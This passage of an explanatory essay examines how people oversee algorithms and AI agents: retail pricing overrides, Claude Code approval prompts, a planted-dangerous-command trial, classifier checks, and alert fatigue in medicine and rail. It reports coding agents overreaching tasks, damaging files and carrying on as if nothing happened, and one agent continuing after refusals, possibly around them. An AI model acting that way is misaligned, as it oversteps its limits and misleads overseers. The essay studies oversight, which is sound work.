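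The researchers then interviewed 14 employees, including 10 of the decision makers, to find out why. They propose two explanations. The first is "overconfident troubleshooting". When the simple formula produced a surprising number, allocators made up a story about how its inputs had led to that number, and used the story to overrule the formula. For example, an allocator might decide that one slow week had lowered the average and should be ignored. The second is that allocators knew respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine learning model, which reassured them when they could not judge its advice for themselves.

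The two algorithms differed in their data, their complexity and the involvement of colleagues, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference in acceptance came from interpretability alone. The researchers attribute the higher acceptance to colleagues' involvement together with a model that allocators could not interrogate.

The allocators who overruled the formula had examined its advice, perhaps too confidently. Those who accepted the complex model's advice had less to examine, and some may have accepted it without weighing it. An auditor who looked only at acceptance rates could easily worry about the allocators who overruled the formula and overlook those who accepted advice without weighing it.

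### Clearance prices at Zara

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied a larger set of records from the clothing retailer Zara. During end-of-season sales, each country's manager decides every week which prices to cut. Managers traditionally cut a price when stock seemed likely to outlast the sale. They also merged groups of products at a single price, which left them fewer prices to set.

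In 2008 Zara tested software that forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue. Clearance revenue rose by 5.8% in the two pilot countries. Zara then introduced the software elsewhere but let managers make the final decision on prices. Their pay depended on the revenue they generated, so the company expected them to follow the recommendations willingly.

Many did not. These figures come from the winter 2010 sale, when Zara operated in 56 countries:

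| Manager's decision | Countries with Zara's own stores | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Set the recommended price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving alone. The median recommended cut was zero, while the median cut managers made was about 20%.

Managers' old habits explain part of the gap. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left and would sell 70 of them at €50 or all 100 at €30. The higher price brings in €3,500 and the lower one €3,000, so the shop earns more by leaving 30 coats unsold. But the higher price looks like a failure to a manager used to clearing the racks. In countries with Zara's own stores, managers were 2.3% more likely to depart from the recommendation for each additional week that stock was likely to last, and their departures were 10.8% larger.

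More work affected the two groups of managers differently. With each additional price to set, managers of Zara's own stores were 6.8% more likely to depart from the software's advice. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to follow it more. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca interpret this to mean that busy managers either fell back on the old rule or handed the work to the software. If so, busy franchise managers might have followed the advice more because they thought less about each price.

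Another reason adherence is an imperfect measure of influence is that the records show the price the manager chose but not the price the manager had in mind before seeing the recommendation. Some of the 61% may be managers who ignored the software and happened to reach the same price, which could easily happen when the software recommended no change and the manager already planned none.

Zara later changed managers' screens to show the revenue figure that the software was maximising, but this had no significant effect on adherence. After the company also added a reference point to help managers interpret the figure, adherence rose by 9.5 percentage points in franchise countries, so at least some managers there were evidently still looking at the screen.

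The 5.8% gain in the pilot measures the benefit of introducing the software. It does not show how much revenue Zara lost each time a manager overrode the software, or whether some overrides were improvements.

### Blocking overrides at random at Zalando

A simple comparison of overridden and accepted recommendations can mislead, because people choose which recommendations to override. Suppose managers override an algorithm's prices only to discount products that are selling badly, and each discounted product earns €4 instead of the €3 it would have earned at the algorithm's price. The discounts added €1 per product, but they seem harmful when the discounted products are compared with the others, which earn €10 each.

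An experiment can avoid this problem by letting people propose overrides and then blocking some of them at random:

value of overrides = average result when overrides take effect − average result when the company blocks them

Both averages cover cases that a person wanted to override, so any difference comes from the override itself.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer that employs three of the four researchers. An algorithm sets Zalando's prices separately for each country. Specialist managers can then lower a product's price, but only by choosing a single discount that applies in every country. Their changes affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

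For the first experiment, the researchers used the company's forecasts to compare the profit margin at each manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price. They took the half of the managers' changes that looked worst by this measure and blocked some of them at random. The managers did not know about the experiment and so could not adjust their behaviour. The second experiment covered 650,000 products and blocked changes at random whatever their forecast quality. The table shows the effects of blocking on products whose prices managers had tried to change:

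| Effect of blocking managers' changes | First experiment: worst-looking half | Second experiment: all changes |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Prices | +30% | about +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | no significant change |

The profit increase in the first experiment looks very large partly because the base was small. With the managers' discounts in place, losses on some of these products would have offset profits on others. Both experiments were also short. If clothes left unsold at the higher price later needed a deeper discount, two weeks of results would make blocking look better than it was.

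In the second experiment, profit fell when the researchers blocked the half of managers' changes with the better forecasts, so those changes had been helping the company. Blocking the other half seemed to raise profit, but this effect was not statistically significant. Zalando could therefore do better by screening managers' changes than by accepting or rejecting all of them.

### Private information or misplaced confidence

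The helpful overrides at Zalando are good evidence for giving managers discretion, but not necessarily that managers knew something the algorithm didn't. Managers follow fashion trends that are hard to turn into data, and knowing them may have improved their prices. But managers could also break limits that Zalando had imposed on the algorithm, such as a maximum weekly price change. Huelden and colleagues believe this freedom helps explain the results. A manager might have beaten the algorithm by making a large price cut that was justified by the algorithm's own forecast but prevented by its limits.

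Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, provide stronger evidence that managers' knowledge is useful. At Peru's environmental enforcement agency, they randomly assigned analysts to receive cases chosen by either managers or an algorithm. Replacing the managers reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. Suggesting completion dates while leaving people in charge increased it by about 4 points. Because the experiment replaced managers entirely, it measures the overall value of their judgement rather than the value of particular overrides.

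Experience can also mislead people. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes staff who ordered less than an automated system proposed after a product had run out, when a shortage would seem to call for ordering more. The researchers attribute this to "censorship bias". If a shop stocks 40 loaves and sells out by noon, it records 40 sales, even if 70 customers wanted one. Staff who treat sales as demand will think the system's larger order is too high, cut it, and run out again. Their overrides make the results worse even though they have local experience and are paying attention.

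Interviews can uncover reasoning like this, but knowledgeable people and people with misplaced confidence may give equally persuasive accounts. Randomly blocking overrides is a better test of whether they help. Courts could hardly block judges' decisions at random, so researchers rely on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Like the reviews of hospital charts, neither method measures whether people pay attention to the advice. To find out whether advice has any influence, researchers need to vary the advice itself, as in Albright's comparison of similar bail cases with and without a recommendation.

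## Approving the actions of AI agents

People who oversee a coding agent judge actions rather than advice. The agent proposes a step and the person decides whether to allow it, often dozens of times in a session. The companies that make these agents can log every decision. They can also test whether changing the text of an approval prompt changes the decision, which is much harder to do with a judge's bail decisions.

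### How a coding agent asks permission

A coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands in a shell, the program that carries out typed instructions to a computer. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the software pauses before most edits, commands and web requests. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a page of the product's documentation, shows an example in which the agent wants to run a project's tests. The prompt displays a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and four options:

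- Approve the command once.
- Approve it and stop asking about commands that begin the same way.
- Approve it and let an automated check review later actions.
- Refuse it.

A user who refuses an action can give a reason, which the software passes to the agent before the agent continues. If the user gives no reason, the agent usually stops and waits.

The option to stop asking lasts longer for some actions than for others:

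| Action | Does Manual mode ask? | How long "don't ask again" lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files in the project folder | No | Not applicable |
| Running a shell command | Yes, except for some read-only commands | Permanently, for that command in that project |
| Editing a file | Yes, with a few exceptions | Until the session ends |
| Fetching a web page | Yes, except from some documentation sites | Permanently, for that site in that project |

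Users can also write their own rules to allow, ask about or deny a whole class of actions. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes broader settings, including one that lets the agent edit any file in the project folder without asking. Bypass mode turns off nearly all prompts and safety checks, and Anthropic advises using it only in an isolated environment where the agent cannot damage the user's computer. The first time users turn on bypass mode, the software shows a warning and asks them to accept responsibility. It normally doesn't show the warning again in later sessions.

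Other products require approval for different actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor could change files inside the project without the user's approval, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot needed approval first.

A programmer who lets an AI agent run a class of commands without asking no longer reviews each one, but the software saves that rule in a settings file that others can read. The choice can be sensible, for example when the commands only run tests. Someone who approves every prompt without reading it gives the agent almost the same freedom, but the log records each action as authorised by a person.

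### Approval rates for prompts and plans

Anthropic reported a 97% approval rate in August 2026, up from the 93% it reported in March. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad actions, or Anthropic may have changed how it counted.

Neither rate proves that users were inattentive. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are for actions the user should refuse, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the prompts, which is more than real users approve. A user who refused 30 prompts at random would approve 97% and let through nearly all of the 10 bad actions.

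The rate also covers only the prompts that users still see. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. 62% of users had tried bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. A user who found every prompt tiresome could therefore switch the prompts off and no longer be counted in the approval rate.

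Claude Code can research a task and present a plan before it changes anything. Users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that they save their attention for decisions where it seems to matter. A plan appears once and describes the whole task in ordinary language, while a permission prompt may be one of a hundred and show only a cryptic command.

Part of the difference probably has nothing to do with attention. A user can reject a sound plan because they have thought of something better. The option to reject is labelled "No, keep planning", so choosing it is a normal step in the work and doesn't imply that the agent has done something dangerous. Plans may also be wrong more often than individual commands.

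### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Approval rates are more informative when a particular action is known to be bad. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, to work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. This was a planted error, a known fault inserted to test whether an overseer notices it. Approving the prompt did not run the command.

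The testers refused it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block each action, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The published counts imply this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
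| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused six of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. They would have refused about 17 if they had caught these at the same rate as the commands the classifier stopped, so testers were less likely to catch the commands that the classifier missed.

Human testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate did not fall, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise. Turan's simulated reviewer also tires, but only after a run of perfect reviews. These testers missed about five in six dangerous commands from the start, so most would have gone through even if nobody had tired.

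The decline also comes from comparing different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized the command's position in the session. If the position depended on how the session went, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

The testers worked in an environment prepared for the study and had no code or data of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than a programmer whose company's database is at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, although not on what, and that may have made them more careful. The trial recorded only whether they approved the command. Those who approved it may not have read it, may have read it without seeing the danger, or may have noticed the danger but assumed that nothing in a test could do harm.

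A catch rate is also hard to interpret without the false alarm rate from the same trial, since a reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command. Anthropic did not publish how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this trial. In an earlier Anthropic test on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions, so its high catch rate is unlikely to come from blocking indiscriminately.

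In the same set of tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the employee had said as permission. Some of the 52 actions were collected because an employee had refused them, so attentive people do catch real mistakes.

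Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the company benefits when agents can work longer without interruption. Some outside testing supports the classifier, though Anthropic arranged it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted on his blog that automatic checking is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

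The gap between the classifier and the testers in the trial is so large that none of these limits is likely to reverse their ranking under the same conditions. It is much less certain that programmers catch about 13.6% of dangerous commands in their own work.

### Comparing real sessions

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined sessions from ordinary use that its safety software had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. A score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. By Anthropic's count, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained harm scored 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checking.

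Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill, projects and the risks they took. Anthropic also compared only flagged sessions, so the comparison doesn't account for how often each mode was flagged. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety software flags 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automatic ones. At the published rates, about six of the manual sessions and seven of the automatic ones would contain serious unrequested harm, and automatic mode's apparent advantage would disappear. The real flagging rates could just as easily make the advantage larger, but Anthropic did not publish them.

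### Rules that users write in advance

If people approve too much when an agent interrupts them, they might do better to decide beforehand what it may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them (overreach).

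People in one group approved or refused each of the 18 actions themselves. In a second group, an AI model approved eight actions and referred the other 10, including every action that overreached, to the participant. People in the third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

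| | Approve every action | AI review first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on rules and decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with AI review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

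Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so the rules settled few cases on their own. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreaching actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. In all, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, and participants had personally approved 90% of them.

Some participants approved actions they had earlier said they would not want. Participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts that concerned an action they had marked "never" in a questionnaire before the simulated day began. Despite that, people with their own rules felt about as much in control as the other groups.

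These approvals do not show that people had stopped reading. Among participants asked to review every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Overall, this group approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of those that overreached. If refusing an overreaching action counts as a hit and refusing a necessary one as a false alarm, these averages give a d′ (sensitivity) of about 1.8 and a c (bias) of about 0.7. Participants therefore distinguished the two kinds of action fairly well but leaned toward approval.

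Yan also defined overreach by the assigned task rather than by what the participant wanted. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may have thought about it and decided it was a good idea. The airport call was overreach by this definition, though few people would object to it.

Yan's experiment can't explain why people with their own rules had a higher approval rate. Some of the difference is due to selection, because the people most opposed to an action could choose "never" and then received no prompt about it. Selection does not explain why this group blocked less overreach overall. Yan assigned some people to the group after the initial randomisation to even out the numbers, but the result was similar without them.

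The AI review also provides a small test of whether people pay more attention when prompts are fewer and more relevant. Overreach made up seven of 18 prompts (39%) for people asked to approve every action and seven of 10 (70%) for people with AI review. The group with AI review did not refuse overreach more often. But the whole study took about 11 minutes, so people who saw 18 prompts had little time to tire of them.

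### Reports of damaged files

Experiments use harmless commands, so they cannot show what happens when oversight of a real agent fails. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports covered 13 agent products, and most came from issue pages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of the 290 reports, 158 described harm that had definitely occurred, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage.

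The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to develop their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output. A report could have several causes:

| Cause | Reports | Share of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model chose a wrong action or did not follow instructions | 168 | 58% |
| The software around the model failed to prevent the harm | 218 | 75% |
| Review by the user failed | 105 | 36% |

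Of the 105 reports that involved user review, 80 concerned people who had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, a prompt appeared but did not give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a command to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains, and even an attentive user would have to open the script to find out what that is.

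Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. The counts are consistent with this, but most of the 80 reports could equally describe people who wanted a faster agent and accepted the risk. The distinction matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because more careful reading would not have helped people who received no prompt and would often have done little for those who received an uninformative one.

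Where the reports gave enough detail, 40% of the losses were at least partly unrecoverable. Of the affected users, 83% noticed immediately, 10% found out later, and 8% still didn't know when someone else reported the problem. In 68% of cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong.

People chose to publish these reports, so they over-represent dramatic losses and leave out the sessions that went well. Many other losses probably went unnoticed and were never reported. The reports therefore cannot show how often agents damage files, or whether users who read the approval prompts lose less work.

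### What practitioners say they do

Logs and incident reports reveal little about why people approve. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. The 107 who answered the questions about permission could select more than one description of their behaviour:

| Statement | Share who selected it |
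|---|---|
| Reads permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Checks which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Looks more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
| Looks more closely at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

Many practitioners seem to ration their attention deliberately. They are more careful at work than on personal projects, and less careful inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant an agent read-only access, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of a computer.

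Some also check after the fact. Of the 115 people in the full survey, 73.9% said they manually reviewed the agent's changes. A programmer who approves an edit without reading it can still inspect it before it reaches anyone else. This may work well for an edit that is easy to reverse, but it comes too late if the agent has deleted a database or leaked a password.

Disengagement better explains other interviewees' accounts. One said they had stopped caring because the requests were so similar. Another described a deadline three hours away and said, "I'm not going to read anything". Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as evidence of what users want, since people may click "allow" out of fatigue or haste.

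Even a user who reads every approval prompt may not know whether their answers made any difference. One practitioner refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner could not tell whether the agent had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals.

The survey probably overstates how carefully people review. Its participants were volunteers, many recruited through online communities and professional contacts, and they described their own behaviour from memory. Salerno and colleagues think that more than a third of practitioners may have become less careful. In the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, while 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. The two groups differ too much to compare directly, but people can sincerely report paying attention and still miss a dangerous command.

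### Automatic checking becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), a Chinese-language beginner's guide, notes that an update on 25 September extended this to every plan. Users can still choose Manual mode, and those who had already chosen another default could keep it.

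In auto mode, the classifier makes most of the decisions that used to require prompts. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot lead it to approve something it would otherwise block. If it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. The software also suspends users' broadest "allow" rules during these sessions, because those rules would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

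For some actions, the change removed review entirely. The agent needs approval before it edits a file in manual mode, but in auto mode most edits inside the project folder go ahead without review by a person or the classifier. Anthropic reasons that programmers can inspect these edits later through version control, which keeps earlier copies of files. But version control keeps only work the programmer has already saved there, and some of the losses that Zhong and colleagues collected involved work that had not been saved in it.

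The decisions that still reach a person are fewer and more varied. According to Anthropic's documentation, they include:

- actions that the user's own rules, or in some cases the organisation's settings, say the software must ask about
- the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project folder
- commands that the software recognises as deleting a critical folder, such as the user's home directory
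- plans, when the user has asked for one before work begins
- further actions after the classifier has blocked three in a row or 20 in a session, until the user approves one and automatic checking resumes.

In the terminal, the prompt about deleting a critical folder has a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, the software blocks the command, and after three unanswered prompts it blocks such commands automatically. This prevents the deletion when the overseer is away, but not when the overseer approves it without reading the prompt.

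Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. It also recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users who follow this advice must decide when a task is risky enough to leave auto mode, because the software may not pause for their approval.

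## How withdrawal hides failures and weakens oversight

Anthropic could count the dangerous commands its testers missed because it had planted those commands itself. In ordinary work nobody marks the errors in advance, so organisations judge an AI system and its overseers by results and logs. Disengagement can make both misleading in four ways:

- Bad advice does no visible harm because nobody follows it.
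- People dismiss a true warning along with the false ones.
- Records count clicks as review.
- Outcome data credit or blame the AI system for decisions that people made alone.

### Bad advice that nobody follows

Suppose people are right 80% of the time when they decide alone, and they follow an AI system in 10% of cases, regardless of whether it is right. Their joint accuracy, meaning the share of final decisions that are correct, is:

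joint accuracy = (share followed × AI accuracy) + (share decided alone × human accuracy)

Suppose people follow the AI's advice in 10% of cases and decide the other 90% themselves, with 80% accuracy. If the AI is right 90% of the time, joint accuracy is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 80%, or 81%. If a faulty update then cuts the AI's accuracy to 70%, joint accuracy falls only to 79%.

A fall of 2 percentage points is hard to tell apart from chance. For a test at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (80% power), the number of cases needed before and after the update is about:

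cases in each period = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the joint accuracy before and after. The less people follow the AI, the longer its failure stays hidden:

| Share of cases in which people follow the AI | Joint accuracy before | Joint accuracy after | Cases needed in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 70% | about 60 |
| 50% | 85% | 75% | about 250 |
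| 25% | 82.5% | 77.5% | about 1,000 |
| 10% | 81% | 79% | about 6,300 |

An office that decides 50 cases a day would need about four months of results after the update to detect the fall in the bottom row. If everyone followed the AI, it would need just over a day.

The office could avoid this problem by comparing the AI's advice directly with the right answers. That would take about 60 cases in each period whether or not anyone followed the advice. But the right answer often remains unknown when nobody acts, as with the patients in the biopsy example who never had a biopsy.

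### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced software to help its child-welfare hotline staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. For each child, the software estimates the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home and the risk that someone will report the family again. It converts each risk to a score from 1 to 20 and shows staff the highest score. When any child's removal score was 18 or more, the software also labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

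Some of the scores were wrong. Because of a technical fault, database queries sometimes returned zeros in place of real information about a family, including its history with child welfare services. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen up to December 2017. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. Where they were wrong, staff often acted as if they had seen the correct score:

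| What staff saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label that the correct score did not justify | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |

Staff investigated cases that deserved the "mandatory" label at about the same rate regardless of the score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

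Staff kept using the software. After its introduction, the share of these high-risk cases that they investigated rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. So their response to the wrong scores was mostly to disregard them, with good reason. They could still read the family's full records and the details of the call, and they had learned to make these decisions before the scores existed.

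Staff judgement protected some families. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case to provide services for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Had staff followed the scores more closely, they would have missed some of these families. Staff also decided against investigating 43% of the families wrongly labelled "mandatory". Below the highest scores, though, they were not noticeably better at spotting a score that was too high.

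The comparison may slightly overstate how well the staff judged risk. The recalculated scores drew on records that had sometimes changed since the call, for example because the county had identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. An investigation could itself turn up information that raised the recalculated score, making the earlier decision to investigate look better informed than it was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

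They report that the fault was discovered some time after the software was introduced, but not how or by whom. They also suggest that staff might have noticed it if the software had shown the information behind each score. This implies that staff corrected for many of the wrong scores without realising the software was broken.

Their disregard plausibly delayed the discovery, though this is uncertain. The county's results gave little reason for concern. The share of investigations that led the county to open a new case for the family rose from 18% before the software to 21% during the period that included the fault. Overrides were also a weak clue. Staff overrode 34% of all "mandatory" labels and 43% of the unjustified ones, so a supervisor who often approved exceptions would have had trouble noticing a few more.

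If staff had noted which facts did not fit a score, and someone had compared those notes, the missing family histories might have stood out. Following every score would have been a worse way to expose the fault, because the evidence would have been cases where the county failed to help a child.

### A failing alert that the override rate could not reveal

Al Wahsh and colleagues searched the Mayo Clinic's roughly 1,500 interruptive alerts for malfunctions. They counted an alert as malfunctioning if it produced an undesired result in clinical work, whether because of faulty logic, incorrect medical content or bad timing. They plotted how often staff overrode each alert and looked for sudden changes, such as a doubling.

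Of the 11 alerts that staff overrode most often, eight had a stable number of overrides and three had a sharp rise. Only these counts distinguished the two groups, because their override rates were almost identical, at 95.0% and 95.3%. When people already dismiss nearly every alert, the override rate has little room to rise when an alert goes wrong.

One of these alerts warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. It surged in April 2023, mostly at one site, and came to account for almost 10% of overridden alerts. The researchers showed the trend to the clinic's panel of more than 30 experts, who were unfamiliar with the alert. A technical team found no error in the alert's logic and no change to the software.

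Interviews with staff provided an explanation. The clinic had ended universal masking for COVID-19 around the time of the surge. Infection control administrators had also originally used the alert to monitor patients, but the clinic later changed it to interrupt nurses and doctors. The nurses at the site, many of them new, considered the alert outside their job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending it silently to the infection control administrators alone.

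The study did not measure whether patients went without the right precautions, so the message nurses dismissed may have been useless or may have pointed to a real gap in infection control. The screening method also included only alerts that people overrode, so it could not find a faulty alert if staff accepted its advice without reading it.

### True warnings among false ones

Staff can dismiss a true alert for the same reason they dismiss false ones. If 1 in 100 dismissed alerts were true, a manager who checked 20 at random would have an 82% chance of finding none, and an accident might be the first sign of the problem.

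On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. Ambulances and other emergency services took 52 more to hospital. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the automatic train control system had lost track of the stopped train. This was conventional automation rather than AI, but its human overseers faced a familiar problem. NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) gives a detailed account of what happened:

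1. Metro divided its track into about 3,000 sections and sent an electrical signal through the rails of each. A train's wheels diverted the signal, so its absence meant that a train was there.
2. On 17 June technicians replaced a part near Fort Totten and increased the power of the signal. A stray signal in the equipment then became strong enough to imitate the normal one, which made the section look empty even with a train on it.
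3. For the next five days, the system failed to detect almost every train that passed through. A train it could not detect received no speed command, which the train treated as an order to stop, but momentum carried each train into the next section.
4. On 22 June a train entered the section at about 25 miles per hour, much slower than the system allowed, and stopped inside it. The system then directed the following train to travel at 55 miles per hour. Its operator applied the emergency brake, but too late to prevent the collision.

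Software in Metro's control centre raised an alarm when the readings from a track section did not match the movement of trains. Each week it produced about 5,000 alarms for sections that seemed occupied when no train was there and 3,000 for sections that seemed empty when a train was there, an average of one alarm every 76 seconds. About 100 of Metro's 3,000 track sections produced most of the alarms.

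The failures at Fort Totten would have set off alarms of this kind, but Metro classed these alarms as minor. If no controller responded to a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it.

The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers. But it did not blame them for the collision, finding that they could not reasonably have known the trains were about to collide. Their screens were not designed to warn of a collision, it was unclear what they were supposed to do about the alarms, and the display could return to normal without any action from them.

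Instead, it named two probable causes. The track equipment failed, and Metro had not ensured that technicians everywhere used an improved test that would have exposed the fault. Metro had developed this test after two near-collisions in 2005. The contributing causes included Metro's failure to maintain and monitor the train control system properly. For five days, someone who investigated the alarms might have found the faulty section, although the alarms did not create the fault and could not realistically have helped anyone stop the second train in its last seconds.

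Other people had also become used to the symptoms. Train operators did not report brief losses of speed commands, because these were common. The day after the replacement, a maintenance crew saw the section switch between occupied and empty but did not report it because the problem seemed to clear by itself. At the site of the 2005 near-collisions, stored data showed that the equipment had periodically failed to detect trains since at least 1988.

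In the San Francisco overdose, by contrast, heeding a single alert could have prevented the harm. According to Salber (2015), in *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine’s computer age*, the unit error occurred while the doctor was correcting her original order. A pharmacist had asked her to change the dose to 160 milligrams, but when she typed 160, the software kept the unit from the earlier order.

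Colleagues had advised the doctor who dismissed the alert to "just ignore the alerts", according to *Alert Fatigue* (2019) on PSNet, AHRQ's patient safety website. Advice like this can lead people to disengage before they have had time to learn whether the alerts are useful.

The overdose began with the software's choice of unit, but the doctor and the pharmacist each ignored a correct warning, and acting on either would have stopped the order. The remaining safeguards were weaker. Salber reports that the nurse was working on an unfamiliar ward and that the boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), the nurse wondered whether the boy was part of a research programme. Her barcode scan could only confirm that 39 tablets matched the incorrect order.

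PSNet describes a similar case involving the seizure drug phenytoin. A busy resident (a doctor in training) who was unfamiliar with the ordering software overrode an alert about an unusually high dose. The hospital pharmacy probably missed or overrode an alert too, and a community pharmacy did not question the prescription. The patient suffered temporary poisoning. The hospital then changed the software's default from three doses a day to one, which removed a source of the error but did not make staff more likely to read alerts.

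Larger reviews suggest that harm occurs after overridden alerts, but uncommonly. AHRQ summarises two studies of overrides. In one, on antibiotic prescriptions, many overdoses reached patients and caused symptoms. In the other, in intensive care, most overrides did no harm, but the researchers found seven cases of harm from drugs.

### Clicks that count as review

Alert logs can make inattentive review look thorough. *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts* examined alerts in an outpatient pharmacy's dispensing software from October to December 2024. During that period, 73 pharmacists overrode 93,010 alerts, or about 1,270 each. They overrode each alert by clicking one of four buttons, and in 89.4% of cases they chose "Clinician Reviewed". Only 1.2% of the overridden drug interaction alerts had a comment explaining the decision.

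An inspector would find roughly 83,000 entries confirming a review, whether or not the pharmacists had read the alerts.

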